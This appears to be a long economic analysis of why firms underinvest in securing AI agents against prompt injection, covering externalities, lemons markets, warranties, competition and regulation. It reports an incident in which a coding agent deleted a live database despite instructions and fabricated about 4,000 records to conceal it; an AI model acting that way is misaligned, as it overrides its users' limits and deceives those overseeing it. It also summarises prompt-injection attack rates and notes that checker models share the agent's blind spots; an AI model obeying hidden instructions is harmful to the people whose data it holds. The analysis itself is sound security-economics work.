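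In this model, each deployer keeps adding checks until one more would cost as much as the deployer's share of the loss it would prevent. From society's point of view, the deployer should bear the whole loss. Because each additional check costs more than the last, a deployer that bears any smaller share checks too little, and its checking approaches zero as its share does.

How much this matters depends heavily on the share of the loss that the company bears. In the earlier worked example, a company about to let an agent handle its customer mail faced a possible loss of $4 million, of which outsiders would bear three-quarters. The table varies the company's share and keeps everything else the same.

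| Company's share of the loss | Company's best spending | Avoidable cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $900,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $183,000 | $49,000 |
| 75% | $246,000 | $8,000 |
| 100% | $300,000 | $0 |

The company stops spending on security altogether once its share of the loss falls to about 6%. A company that bears three-quarters of the loss still spends less than it should, but this does little harm. The first dollars of security spending prevent far more loss than the last, and a company with a moderate share of the loss already has reason to spend those first dollars.

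Catalini and colleagues add that checking is partly a public good, meaning that others benefit from it without paying. A firm that finds a new way to trick agents, or builds a tool to detect such tricks, makes other firms safer too. In their model, making each deployer bear the full loss is enough to produce the right amount of checking. That seems too optimistic, because a firm that pays for all the harm its own agent does still earns nothing from the attacks its discoveries prevent elsewhere, unless it can sell those discoveries. The argument is also purely theoretical. They predict the direction of the error but offer no data on what share of the loss deployers actually bear.

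### Dependence on three model providers

The losses so far begin with one firm's agent, but a flaw in a widely used model could compromise agents at thousands of firms at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI, although his co-authors include researchers from universities and AI companies.

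Older software has already caused failures of this kind. Moore describes a spike in ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, among organisations whose Windows computers shared files through the same vulnerable protocol. Agents can also share a weakness in the product built on the model. Trout and colleagues mention a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data.

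A deployer usually picks the model that works best for the price. If most other deployers use the same model, its choice makes any simultaneous failure a little larger, but it has no reason to take that into account. Simultaneous failures may also do more total damage than the same failures would separately, because the specialists who could help are all busy at once. Insurers call the risk of such simultaneous losses accumulation risk. Using a second AI system to check the first may not help much. Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems with the same architecture tend to have the same blind spots, so a hidden instruction that fools the agent may also fool its checker.

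Trout and colleagues also give reasons to worry less. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Prompt injections have spread from agent to agent only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Providers also patch flaws quickly. However, backups help more with reliability than with security, since switching models keeps a service running but doesn't recover stolen data.

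Concentration also has an advantage. When a provider makes its model harder to trick, every agent that uses the model becomes safer, including agents whose deployers spend nothing on security. The provider's incentive to invest therefore matters more than any single deployer's.

### How much of the damage hits the deployer?

Much of the damage agents do falls on the firms that use them, which reduces the externality. Trout and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. They also describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Neither case involved an attacker, but a hijacked agent could harm the firm using it just as easily.

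This objection is largely right for some agents. A firm whose agent only edits internal code probably bears most of the loss from a compromise, and the table above suggests that its under-investment would do little harm. The externality should be largest for agents that hold other people's data or can write to outsiders, such as the furniture shop's agent.

But bearing its own losses doesn't always give a firm enough reason to protect itself. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm game, each firm bears all its own losses, yet both can still end up unprotected because neither pays for the losses it causes the other.

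A firm that considers only its own losses may also buy the wrong kind of protection. If it mainly worries that an agent will delete its files, good backups are a cheap and sensible solution, but they don't help customers whose records the agent has already sent to a thief.

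## Why is it hard for buyers to judge how secure an agent is?

A firm that would bear every loss from a compromised agent may still buy an insecure one because it can't tell which agents are secure. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this problem can drive good products out of a market, leaving what economists call a "market for lemons". In Moore's version, a town has ten good cars worth $2,000 each and ten bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they won't pay extra for quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so only lemons are sold, for $1,000 each.

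### How secure agents get priced out

Suppose two vendors sell agents that look identical, and each charges as much as buyers will pay. A yearly licence for the secure agent is worth $200 to a buyer and costs $165 to supply. The insecure agent is worth $120 and costs $100. If buyers could tell them apart, selling the secure agent would create a gain of $35 and selling the insecure one $20, so the secure agent is the better product even after its extra cost.

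Suppose a secure agent is worth $200 to buyers and costs $165 to supply, while an insecure one is worth $120 and costs $100. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and who expect an even mix, will pay at most $160, the average of the two values. The secure vendor would lose $5 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers realise that only insecure agents remain, the price falls to $120, and the gain per sale (value minus cost) drops from $35 to $20.

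The secure vendor could stay in the market if buyers believed that at least 56% of agents were secure, because they would then pay at least $165. But at $165 the secure vendor only breaks even, while the insecure vendor makes $65 a sale, so any vendor that quietly cut its security spending would profit immediately.

The example includes only the buyers' own losses. If each insecure licence also caused $25 of expected harm to outsiders, such as the furniture shop's customers, every remaining sale would make society $5 worse off.

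Moore argues that software security is a market of this kind. Buyers choose based on what they can see, such as price and the user interface, so developers focus on those. A breach reveals poor security, but the absence of a breach may just be luck. The assumption that sellers know the quality of what they sell fits agents poorly, because an agent's vendor may not know how easily attackers could trick the agent. A vendor that can't charge more for security also has little reason to find out.

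### Why agents are harder to inspect than ordinary software

A flaw in an ordinary program usually remains until someone changes the program, so what a buyer learns from testing one version stays true of that version. An agent, by contrast, may resist an attack once and fail against the same attack the next time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated successful attacks on the same models and found that many failed on the second run. A short test can therefore miss a serious weakness. If an attack works once in 200 tries on average, and the tries are independent, a tester who makes 100 tries has a 61% chance of seeing no successes. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.5%, the tester would need about 600 tries without a success.

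The model behind the agent can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that safety filters divert some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A buyer who ran that test would have learned mainly about the security of Opus 4.8. Some buyers don't choose a model at all. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, selects the model automatically.

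Results also depend on what the deployer connects to the agent and how much it lets the agent do alone, so Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers false assurance. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, for example, all 200 attempts at an attack failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

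Finally, attackers adapt to defences, so a good score against known attacks can be misleading. Anthropic published results from two versions of an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, an AI security company. With the earlier version, 2.68% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 9.26% on Fable 5.1. With a version trained for longer and on more varied attacks, the rates were 90.93% for Opus 5 and 56.87% for Fable 5.1. A buyer would have picked Opus 5 after the first test and Fable 5.1 after the second. The ranking also reversed with an extra filter for injected instructions switched on, although all the rates were much lower. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the 40 scenarios in the test, an advantage real criminals would rarely have, so the reversal matters more to a buyer than the absolute rates.

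### What the published numbers measure

Public competitions provide much of the evidence on how well models resist attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which volunteers attacked agents built on 22 models, both by addressing them directly and by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Dziemian and colleagues describe another competition, limited to hidden instructions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models doing tasks such as sorting email or reviewing code. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

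Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had an easier job than a real criminal would because they could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the rates reflect where they put their effort. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these rates as measures of security in real use.

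A different test gave the winner of that competition a much worse score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, the rate was 33.6%. The difference is unsurprising because the benchmark used selected attacks, while the competition's 0.5% is an average over everything participants tried, including clumsy early attempts.

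Model providers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other in September 2026. The table shows some of their results for prompt injection.

| Model | Test | What the percentage means | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Anthropic |
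| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker, coding tasks, no extra filter | Share of all attempts | 56.87% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's browser test, with its strongest safeguards | Share of all attempts | 0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions | Average share of attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |

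A vendor selling an agent built on Fable 5.1 could truthfully quote 0%, and a rival could truthfully quote 56.87%. OpenAI's 0.21% has another weakness, because OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models against prompt injection and to test them. A model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against an unfamiliar one. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 3.77% on OpenAI's test and 27.0% on Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the 3.77% is not the probability of a breach in real use.

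Only the Gray Swan benchmark appears in both cards, and Fable 5.1's rate on it is about an eighth of Astra's. The two results aren't fully comparable, though. The companies report slightly different numbers of attacks (1,804 and 1,810) and had different safeguards switched on. The attacks also come from past competitions, and Anthropic notes that models targeted in those competitions tend to score worse because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic excludes its own targeted models from its results. Fable 5.1 may well be harder to trick than Astra, but the cards don't show how much of the gap would remain under identical conditions or in a buyer's own systems.

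These two companies at least publish figures. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents they studied disclosed no internal safety test results. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers criticize many developers in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* for focusing on the underlying model and saying little about the agent built on top. Some developers may have published more since the end of 2025.

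Secure vendors gain less from publishing their test results when buyers can't compare them. A vendor can choose among tests that give anything from 0% to 57% for the same model, so a good result is weak evidence of security. If buyers could compare results, then in theory the most secure vendor would publish first, the next most secure would publish to distinguish itself from those that hadn't, and so on. Buyers could then treat a failure to publish as a sign of weaker security.

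### When a signal of quality works

Outside certification can make it even harder for buyers to judge security, as website trust seals show. These seals were badges from certification companies that vouched for a site's practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman used data on website safety to check certified sites. He found that sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal.

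TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved the seal, and dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable than sites people already trusted did. This is adverse selection, in which the people with the worst risks tend to be the most eager to buy insurance, or the sellers of the worst products the most eager to get a seal. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it did indicate trustworthiness.

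The agent example shows why a seal must be strict. A seal that convinced buyers would let the insecure vendor charge $200 instead of $120, so it would pay up to $80 for one. The secure vendor can pay at most $35 without losing money. If the seal costs both vendors the same, the insecure vendor can afford it whenever the secure one can, and buyers learn nothing. For buyers to tell the vendors apart, the seal must cost the insecure vendor at least $80 and the secure vendor at most $35. A strict inspection can create this difference, because an insecure vendor would have to rebuild its product to pass. The same condition applies to government certificates and insurers' audits.

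A warranty can meet the condition without any inspection, because a vendor whose customers suffer more breaches pays out more often. Suppose a breach costs the buyer $1,000, and the yearly chance of one is 2% with the secure agent and 10% with the insecure agent. The buyer then loses an average of $20 a year with the secure agent and $100 with the insecure one, which accounts for the $80 difference in their value. A vendor that promises to repay the whole loss takes on that average cost. If buyers take the warranty as proof of a secure agent, they will pay $220 for an agent that comes with one, which is $200 for the agent and $20 for the expected compensation.

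| | Price | Secure vendor's profit | Insecure vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warranty | $120 | −$45, so it leaves | $20 |
| Warranty that repays the whole loss | $220 | $35 | $20 |
| Warranty whose terms exclude three-quarters of the loss | $205 | $35 | $80 |

The insecure vendor earns no more by copying the secure vendor's full warranty than by selling its agent cheaply without one, but copying the restricted warranty quadruples its profit. Buyers would eventually notice that insecure vendors also offered the restricted warranty, and would stop paying extra for it.

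Some security companies already offer warranties on their own products. *Lemons and Liability*, a 2023 conference talk by Woods, traces them to 2014, when WhiteHat Security promised to pay up to $250,000 towards the breach costs of customers who were hacked. By early 2023, Woods had found 14 vendors with warranties, most with limits of $1 million or more. Among the products for protecting laptops and other devices that the research firm Gartner collects reviews of, 23% came with a warranty. Buyers rated the products with warranties 4.81 on average, compared with 4.46 for the rest.

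Woods takes the higher ratings as evidence that warranties indicate quality. The evidence is weak, because customers who can't observe security may be rating other things, such as ease of use. Comparing breach rates would be much more informative.

The terms can also greatly weaken a warranty. Woods found one with a $5 million limit that fell to $250,000 for customers with 500 terabytes of data or less, and device-protection warranties that often paid at most $1,000 per machine. One application-testing company covered only flaws that were publicly known when it did its audit. Other terms are easier to justify. A backup vendor required customers to use multi-factor authentication and to give each user only the access they needed, because otherwise it would be paying for its customers' carelessness.

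### When neither side can see the other's effort

This difficulty would be severe for an agent warranty. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built with HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of HubSpot and the business using it. Neither can clearly see the other's part in it, so if an attacker steals customer records, each can plausibly blame the other. Moore describes a similar problem in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer can't fully observe each other's security, so both may be tempted to shirk. This is double moral hazard. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

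Dividing the loss from a breach between the provider and the deployer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a breach costs $1,000. For $30 the provider can make its model harder to trick, and for $30 the deployer can narrow the agent's permissions. Each precaution lowers the chance of a breach by five percentage points, which saves $50 on average, so both are worthwhile. If one party bears the whole loss, the other has no reason to spend its $30. If they split the loss equally, neither acts, because each would spend $30 to save itself $25. Each needs to bear at least 60% of the loss to justify its precaution, so no split can motivate both, since their shares would have to total at least 120%.

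The solution is to make payment depend on how careful the other party was, as the backup vendor did. This works for precautions that someone can check afterwards, such as multi-factor authentication. It is harder to check whether an agent had broader permissions than its job required, especially at the half of organisations that can't audit everything their agents do. The provider's effort is even harder to check, because a successful prompt injection doesn't prove that the provider trained the model carelessly.

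A provider that expects careless customers can build in protection. Breeze, for example, requires a human to approve an agent's actions by default, but customers can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

### Which buyers can test for themselves?

The lemons argument, which depends on buyers being unable to observe quality, applies less well to a large bank because it can hire people to attack an agent before buying it. The bank's test can also be more useful than any published score because it can include the bank's actual tools and permissions. If the agent fails, the bank learns which permissions to remove as well as which vendor to avoid.

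Cost limits this kind of testing to large buyers. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes, which is a rough guide to the cost of attracting skilled attackers, though that sum covered 13 models and excludes the organisers' time. In the worked example, replacing an insecure agent with a secure one adds $15 of value per licence, so a $40,000 test would pay for itself only if it led a buyer to switch about 2,700 licences. The threshold would be much lower for an agent that controls payments, where a single breach can cost far more than $1,000.

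Buyers also have trouble getting good attacks to test with. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which worked on the open model Qwen and failed on every closed model. They shared the more dangerous attacks with AI companies and government institutes, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. Withholding those attacks from the public is sensible, but a buyer without its own expert attackers may then test an agent only against attacks the agent can already resist.

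Even a thorough test's results can go out of date when the provider changes the model. A large customer may be able to negotiate advance notice of changes, or the right to keep a fixed version. A buyer could also run an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. But the open models in the competition were generally easier to trick than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

So the reply holds best for banks, large technology companies and government departments that buy many licences or use agents for high-stakes work. A small shop can benefit from these buyers' tests if the vendor then fixes the product it sells to everyone. It gains nothing if the vendor only adds protections to the large customer's contract, or if the large customer quietly buys from someone else.

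## Does competition reduce security spending or increase it?

Many people expect competition to reduce security spending because buyers who can't judge how secure an agent is can still see which agents are on sale and what they do. A vendor that holds its agent back for three months of security work gives its rivals a visible head start and gets little credit for the result. But competition can also increase security spending, because a firm whose agent keeps causing expensive accidents loses business to its rivals.

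### Why vendors ship first and fix later

Anderson's *Economics* asks why Windows was so insecure for so long when Microsoft could have afforded much better security. Part of the answer is a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Buyers wanted the system with the most programs, and software companies wrote for the system with the most buyers. Customers were then locked in, because leaving Windows meant buying new software, converting files and retraining staff. A firm that pulls ahead early in such a market can win most of it and keep it.

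Anderson considers Microsoft's 1990s philosophy, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in a race like that. Microsoft also needed software companies to write for Windows, and security restrictions made their work harder. A vendor in that position lets every program run with full control of the computer and adds security only once its lead is safe. By 2003 Microsoft's customers were so annoyed that Bill Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding, and later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable flaws. Even then, some of the new protection served interests other than the customers'. Anderson cites Peter Gutmann's observation that much more effort went into protecting premium video than users' credit card numbers.

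Anderson sees the same pattern in IBM's mainframes, telephone exchanges and the Symbian phone system. These histories fit the theory well, but they can't show how secure the same products would have been with fewer rivals. And Microsoft improved its security after it had won its market, so its customers' complaints mattered even without a strong competitor.

Cheap repairs also encourage software companies to ship early. A carmaker that finds a fault after selling 100,000 cars has to repair each one, whereas a software company writes a patch once and copies it for almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Because patching costs barely rise with the number of customers, the vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and repairing it once the market has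 grown. When two vendors compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but also spends more on patches.

Early release can still be good for customers, who may be better off with a slightly buggy product than with none while more bugs are fixed. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

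That defence is weaker for agents. No known patch removes prompt injection altogether, and no patch can undo a theft. A model provider can protect every customer at once by updating its own servers, which makes some repairs even cheaper than ordinary patches, but such an update doesn't narrow permissions that a deployer granted too freely.

### What delay costs the firm and everyone else

Suppose the company in the worked example, which wants an agent to handle its customer mail, is racing its rivals. A breach would cost the company $1 million and outsiders $3 million, and without time pressure its best choice is to spend $100,000 on security. If $100,000 of security work delays the agent by two months, and each month of delay costs the company $50,000 in profit on sales lost to faster rivals, then each dollar spent on security costs it another dollar in lost profit.

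The company should then spend another dollar only if doing so cuts its expected loss by more than two dollars. Writing d for the profit lost per dollar of security spending, the best amount becomes

z* = (√(vaL / (1 + d)) − 1) / a

With d at 1, the company spends about $41,000. With d at 3, it spends nothing.

The best choice for society depends on where the lost profit goes. A sale that moves to a rival is mostly a transfer, because the rival gains roughly what the company loses and the customer still gets an agent. Society is worse off only if the rival's agent is less useful, less secure or more expensive to supply. But if the delay makes customers wait longer for an answer, or staff keep doing work the agent could have done, society is worse off because nobody else gains.

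| Profit lost per dollar of security | Company's best spending | Best for everyone if rivals gain the profit | Best for everyone if nobody gains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 | $41,000 | $300,000 | $183,000 |
| $3 | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The complaint that security slows firms down can be partly right. If delay destroys benefits worth three dollars for each dollar spent on security, the ideal amount of security spending falls by two-thirds. The company spends too little even without the delay, and it still spends too little with it, because the delay reduces its own spending to zero.

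The distinction also matters for industry-wide rules. If every firm must do the same security work before release, none loses sales to a faster rival, although customers still have to wait.

The example assumes that delay rises in proportion to spending, which is only roughly true. Removing an unnecessary permission may take an afternoon, while the main drawback of testing by outside attackers is that it takes months. A firm in a hurry would drop the testing first, even if it had plenty of money for security.

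### How rivalry can raise spending

The case that competition helps comes from Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a model of one provider and several competing firms that use its AI model. It covers accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Attackers don't appear in it, but its accident costs follow the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions. The companies act in this order:

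1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the provider's safety work for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Accidents raise a firm's cost of serving each customer. A firm that prevents more of them has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. The firm benefits from those sales, but its rivals lose them, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the shift. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The delay example also depended on sales moving between rivals, but there the firm lost sales by investing in security.

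The size of the effect depends on the number of firms and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four firms, γ is 0.5, and doubling the safety work halves the avoidable accident costs. Under Tsoy's formulas, as long as the firms are adding safety work of their own, total safety investment is about 41% above the level that maximises industry profit but about 6% below the level that maximises market welfare, which also counts customers' gains from buying the products.

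Firms invest more than market welfare requires only when γ²(m − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where m is the number of firms. This takes at least eight firms when γ is 0.5 and at least three when γ is 0.9, and it can't happen with two.

However, adding rivals can reduce how much each firm spends. With γ at 0.5, going from two firms to eight lowers each firm's safety level by about 28%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs. Firms as a group would prefer an even larger cut, so each firm in a crowded market can spend more than the group would prefer while still spending less than it would with fewer rivals.

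The provider's problem is different because its safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider is paid only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gain, and has to do four times as much safety work to make its contribution twice as useful. If the firms are also investing, the provider does only a quarter of the safety work that would be best. The firms would be willing to pay for more if they negotiated together, but each negotiates separately.

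In the model, the firms make up for the provider's shortfall, so the main result is waste, with each firm paying for work the provider could have done once for all of them. This is optimistic for agents, because a deployer can narrow its agent's permissions but usually can't retrain someone else's model to resist hidden instructions.

### What the optimistic case leaves out

In Tsoy's model, firms care about safety because accidents cost them money, through fines or damage to their reputations. If outsiders bear most of the loss, as in the customer-mail example, making an agent safer saves the firm much less money and wins it fewer sales.

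The model also doesn't include a release date. Safety work neither delays the product nor makes it less useful, so firms don't have the reason to cut corners that they would have in a race. Tsoy assumes that adopting AI never lets one firm drive its competitors out of the market, which excludes the kind of gain Microsoft was pursuing. The paper also leaves out catastrophic harm.

The paper's main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers. Firms that invest more than is ideal by that measure may still be investing too little once the harm is counted. In an appendix that includes the harm, the ideal investment can go up or down. Safer products cause fewer accidents per sale, but they are also cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, which creates more chances for accidents.

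In another appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable for some of the accidents. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, nobody's safety investment changes, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. This differs from the earlier warranty example, in which no way of splitting a loss could motivate both the provider and the deploying firm, because here the two bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. They can do that only if the provider can check the work, which it often can't.

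### When a rule for one firm lets another relax

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a provider and a single firm that adapts its model, with no competition between downstream firms. The two companies first agree on how to share revenue, then the provider invests in safety, and then the firm adds more. In one example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

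Suppose a regulator now requires the downstream firm to reach at least 0.49. The provider knows that its partner has to comply, so it stops investing. The firm adds the whole 0.49 and barely breaks even, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. With the same split, a floor of 0.38 lowers safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor makes the product less safe however the two companies share the revenue.

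Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other, because once the provider had done its share, the downstream firm would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. Companies may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds both them and their partners.

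In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for downstream firms never lowers the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before the provider invests, so a provider that cuts safety spending keeps its share. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, and a less safe model earns it less. Whether a weak rule would backfire for agents may depend on whether deployers can renegotiate when a provider's security declines. A large bank might be able to, but a shop that pays the listed price could only leave the provider.

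Laufer and colleagues also assume that safer products bring in more revenue. That holds only if customers can tell which products are safer, and buyers of agents often can't.

### What happened to patches and patient records

The most direct evidence that competition helps comes from software patches. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) measured how long vendors that shared the same flaw took to fix it, and found that both direct rivals and vendors in other markets affected the timing. An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), gives the size of the two effects. Competition for the same customers, who can compare vendors' responses and penalise the slow ones, brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The threat of disclosure brought them forward by about 24 days, because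 one vendor's patch can reveal the flaw to people who want to attack other vendors' customers.

Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% increase in sales. This fits the "sell first, fix later" argument, since a patch is worth more when more customers need it.

These effects are large, but they concern repairs to products already on sale. A vendor that released a careless product and then patched it quickly would score well on this measure. The study doesn't contradict Anderson's account of Windows, because the same competition could lead a vendor to release a worse first version and repair it faster.

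*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the opposite effect even for patches. It examined 586 web browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016, which took an average of 100 days to patch. Publishers released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Publishers with more than 40% or 50% of the market were slower, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of Jo's two methods. A later version of the paper, with data from 2009 to 2018, reached the same conclusions.

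Jo explains the pattern with a model in which browsers are free and users choose only on security. A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have no other browser to switch to. Security is highest with two firms and falls by about a third as the number rises to eight, because each firm can expect to win a smaller share of users by improving. Tsoy similarly finds that extra rivals lower each firm's spending, though the two models work quite differently.

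The browser evidence is narrow. Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 vulnerabilities, so the results largely describe how one company behaved as its market changed. The number of significant browsers ranged only from four to eight, so the data can't be used to test what happens when a monopolist gets its first rival.

Hospital patients rarely see how well their data is protected. Hydari, Gaynor and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, compared about 200 reported data breaches at US hospitals between 2006 and 2011 with the concentration of local hospital markets, and found that more competition went with worse protection. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares, so a market with one hospital scores 10,000 and a market with four equal hospitals scores 2,500. A 100-point rise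 in concentration went with about 5% fewer breaches.

A possible explanation is that hospitals with many rivals move money from data protection to things patients notice. If so, they behave like vendors in a market for lemons. But the study compares different places, and competitive hospital markets tend to be in cities, where hospitals may attract more attacks or report more of them. The estimate is also suspiciously large. A market with five equal hospitals scores 2,000 and one with four scores 2,500, so if the 5% figure held over the whole gap, the market with four would have about 23% fewer breaches.

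None of these studies measured security spending or involved AI agents. Their findings are reasonably consistent if competition improves the parts of security that customers can see and punish firms for neglecting, until there are so many rivals that each firm has too little to gain from improving them. Business customers can notice a late patch, but patients rarely know how a hospital protects its records.

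### When the gain outweighs the delay

Both effects of competition fit into the customer-mail example. Time pressure adds d dollars of lost profit to each dollar of security spending. Let R be the profit that the company would lose after a breach because customers left for its rivals. Its best spending is then

z* = (√(va(L + R) / (1 + d)) − 1) / a

Competition raises spending above the original $100,000 only if R is greater than d × L. If L is $1 million and delay loses the company a dollar of profit for every dollar it spends on security, a breach would have to drive away customers worth more than $1 million in profit. If those customers were worth $3 million, the company would spend about $183,000. If they were worth $7 million, it would spend $300,000, the best amount for everyone when delay only moves sales to rivals.

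Competition is therefore most likely to increase security spending when a short delay costs a firm little, and either accidents are expensive for the firm itself or customers learn about breaches and can switch easily. It is most likely to reduce spending when an early lead lasts for years and customers never find out which firm lost their data. Easy switching can also discourage spending, since customers who would leave after a breach may also leave during a delay. Its overall effect depends on which they react to more strongly.

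### Three races at once

Competition affects deployers, agent developers and model providers differently, because they are racing for different prizes.

The TrendAI survey found that deployers often feel pressure to adopt agents before their competitors do. Many of them probably overestimate the danger of being late. A furniture shop doesn't become more useful to each customer as it gains others, and if it waits three months, it can buy the same agent as its rivals or a better one. It loses three months of savings and perhaps some sales, but seldom the whole market. Tsoy's model fits these firms best, since they compete in ordinary markets and pay for at least some of their agents' mistakes. However, the hospital study suggests that they may still neglect whatever their customers can't see.

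Agent developers are closer to Microsoft's position in the 1990s. A developer that wins users early attracts companies that build tools for its agent, and those tools attract more users. Broad permissions make an agent easier to connect and more impressive in a demonstration, much as full control of the computer made Windows easier to write programs for. Lock-in could also grow as an agent accumulates a customer's settings, memory and connections. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol work against these advantages, because a tool built for one agent can also serve others. If the standards succeed, being first will be worth less, and developers will have less reason to skip security work to be first.

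Model providers compete for developers as well as for users. Trout and colleagues observe that most application developers keep a backup provider, which suggests that lock-in is limited so far. Tsoy briefly extends the analysis to several providers and concludes that competition between them would lower their fees without changing safety investment, as long as switching is costly enough for them to earn a profit. But this extension leaves out the race to release the next model first, which is the competitive pressure that worries people most.

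Providers do some safety work without being forced to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, while most such risk management remained voluntary. But publishing a plan is a small burden compared with falling behind competitors. If a provider delayed a model to make it more secure, that would be stronger evidence that competition doesn't force every company to move as fast as it can.

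## Do customers and investors punish insecure firms enough?

A firm that suffers a breach can lose customers and market value even if no court or regulator acts. If these losses are large enough, reputation could correct much of the under-investment that externalities cause. In the customer-mail example, a breach costs outsiders $3 million. If it also drove away customers worth $3 million in profit, and delay cost nothing, the company would spend the ideal $300,000 on security. The outsiders would still bear their losses, but the company would take as much care as if it had to pay for them.

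### What a breach costs the firm

Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation studied 12,000 cyber incidents that the data company Advisen compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost a company about $200,000, roughly its annual budget for information security. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue, whereas businesses lose an estimated 5% to fraud.

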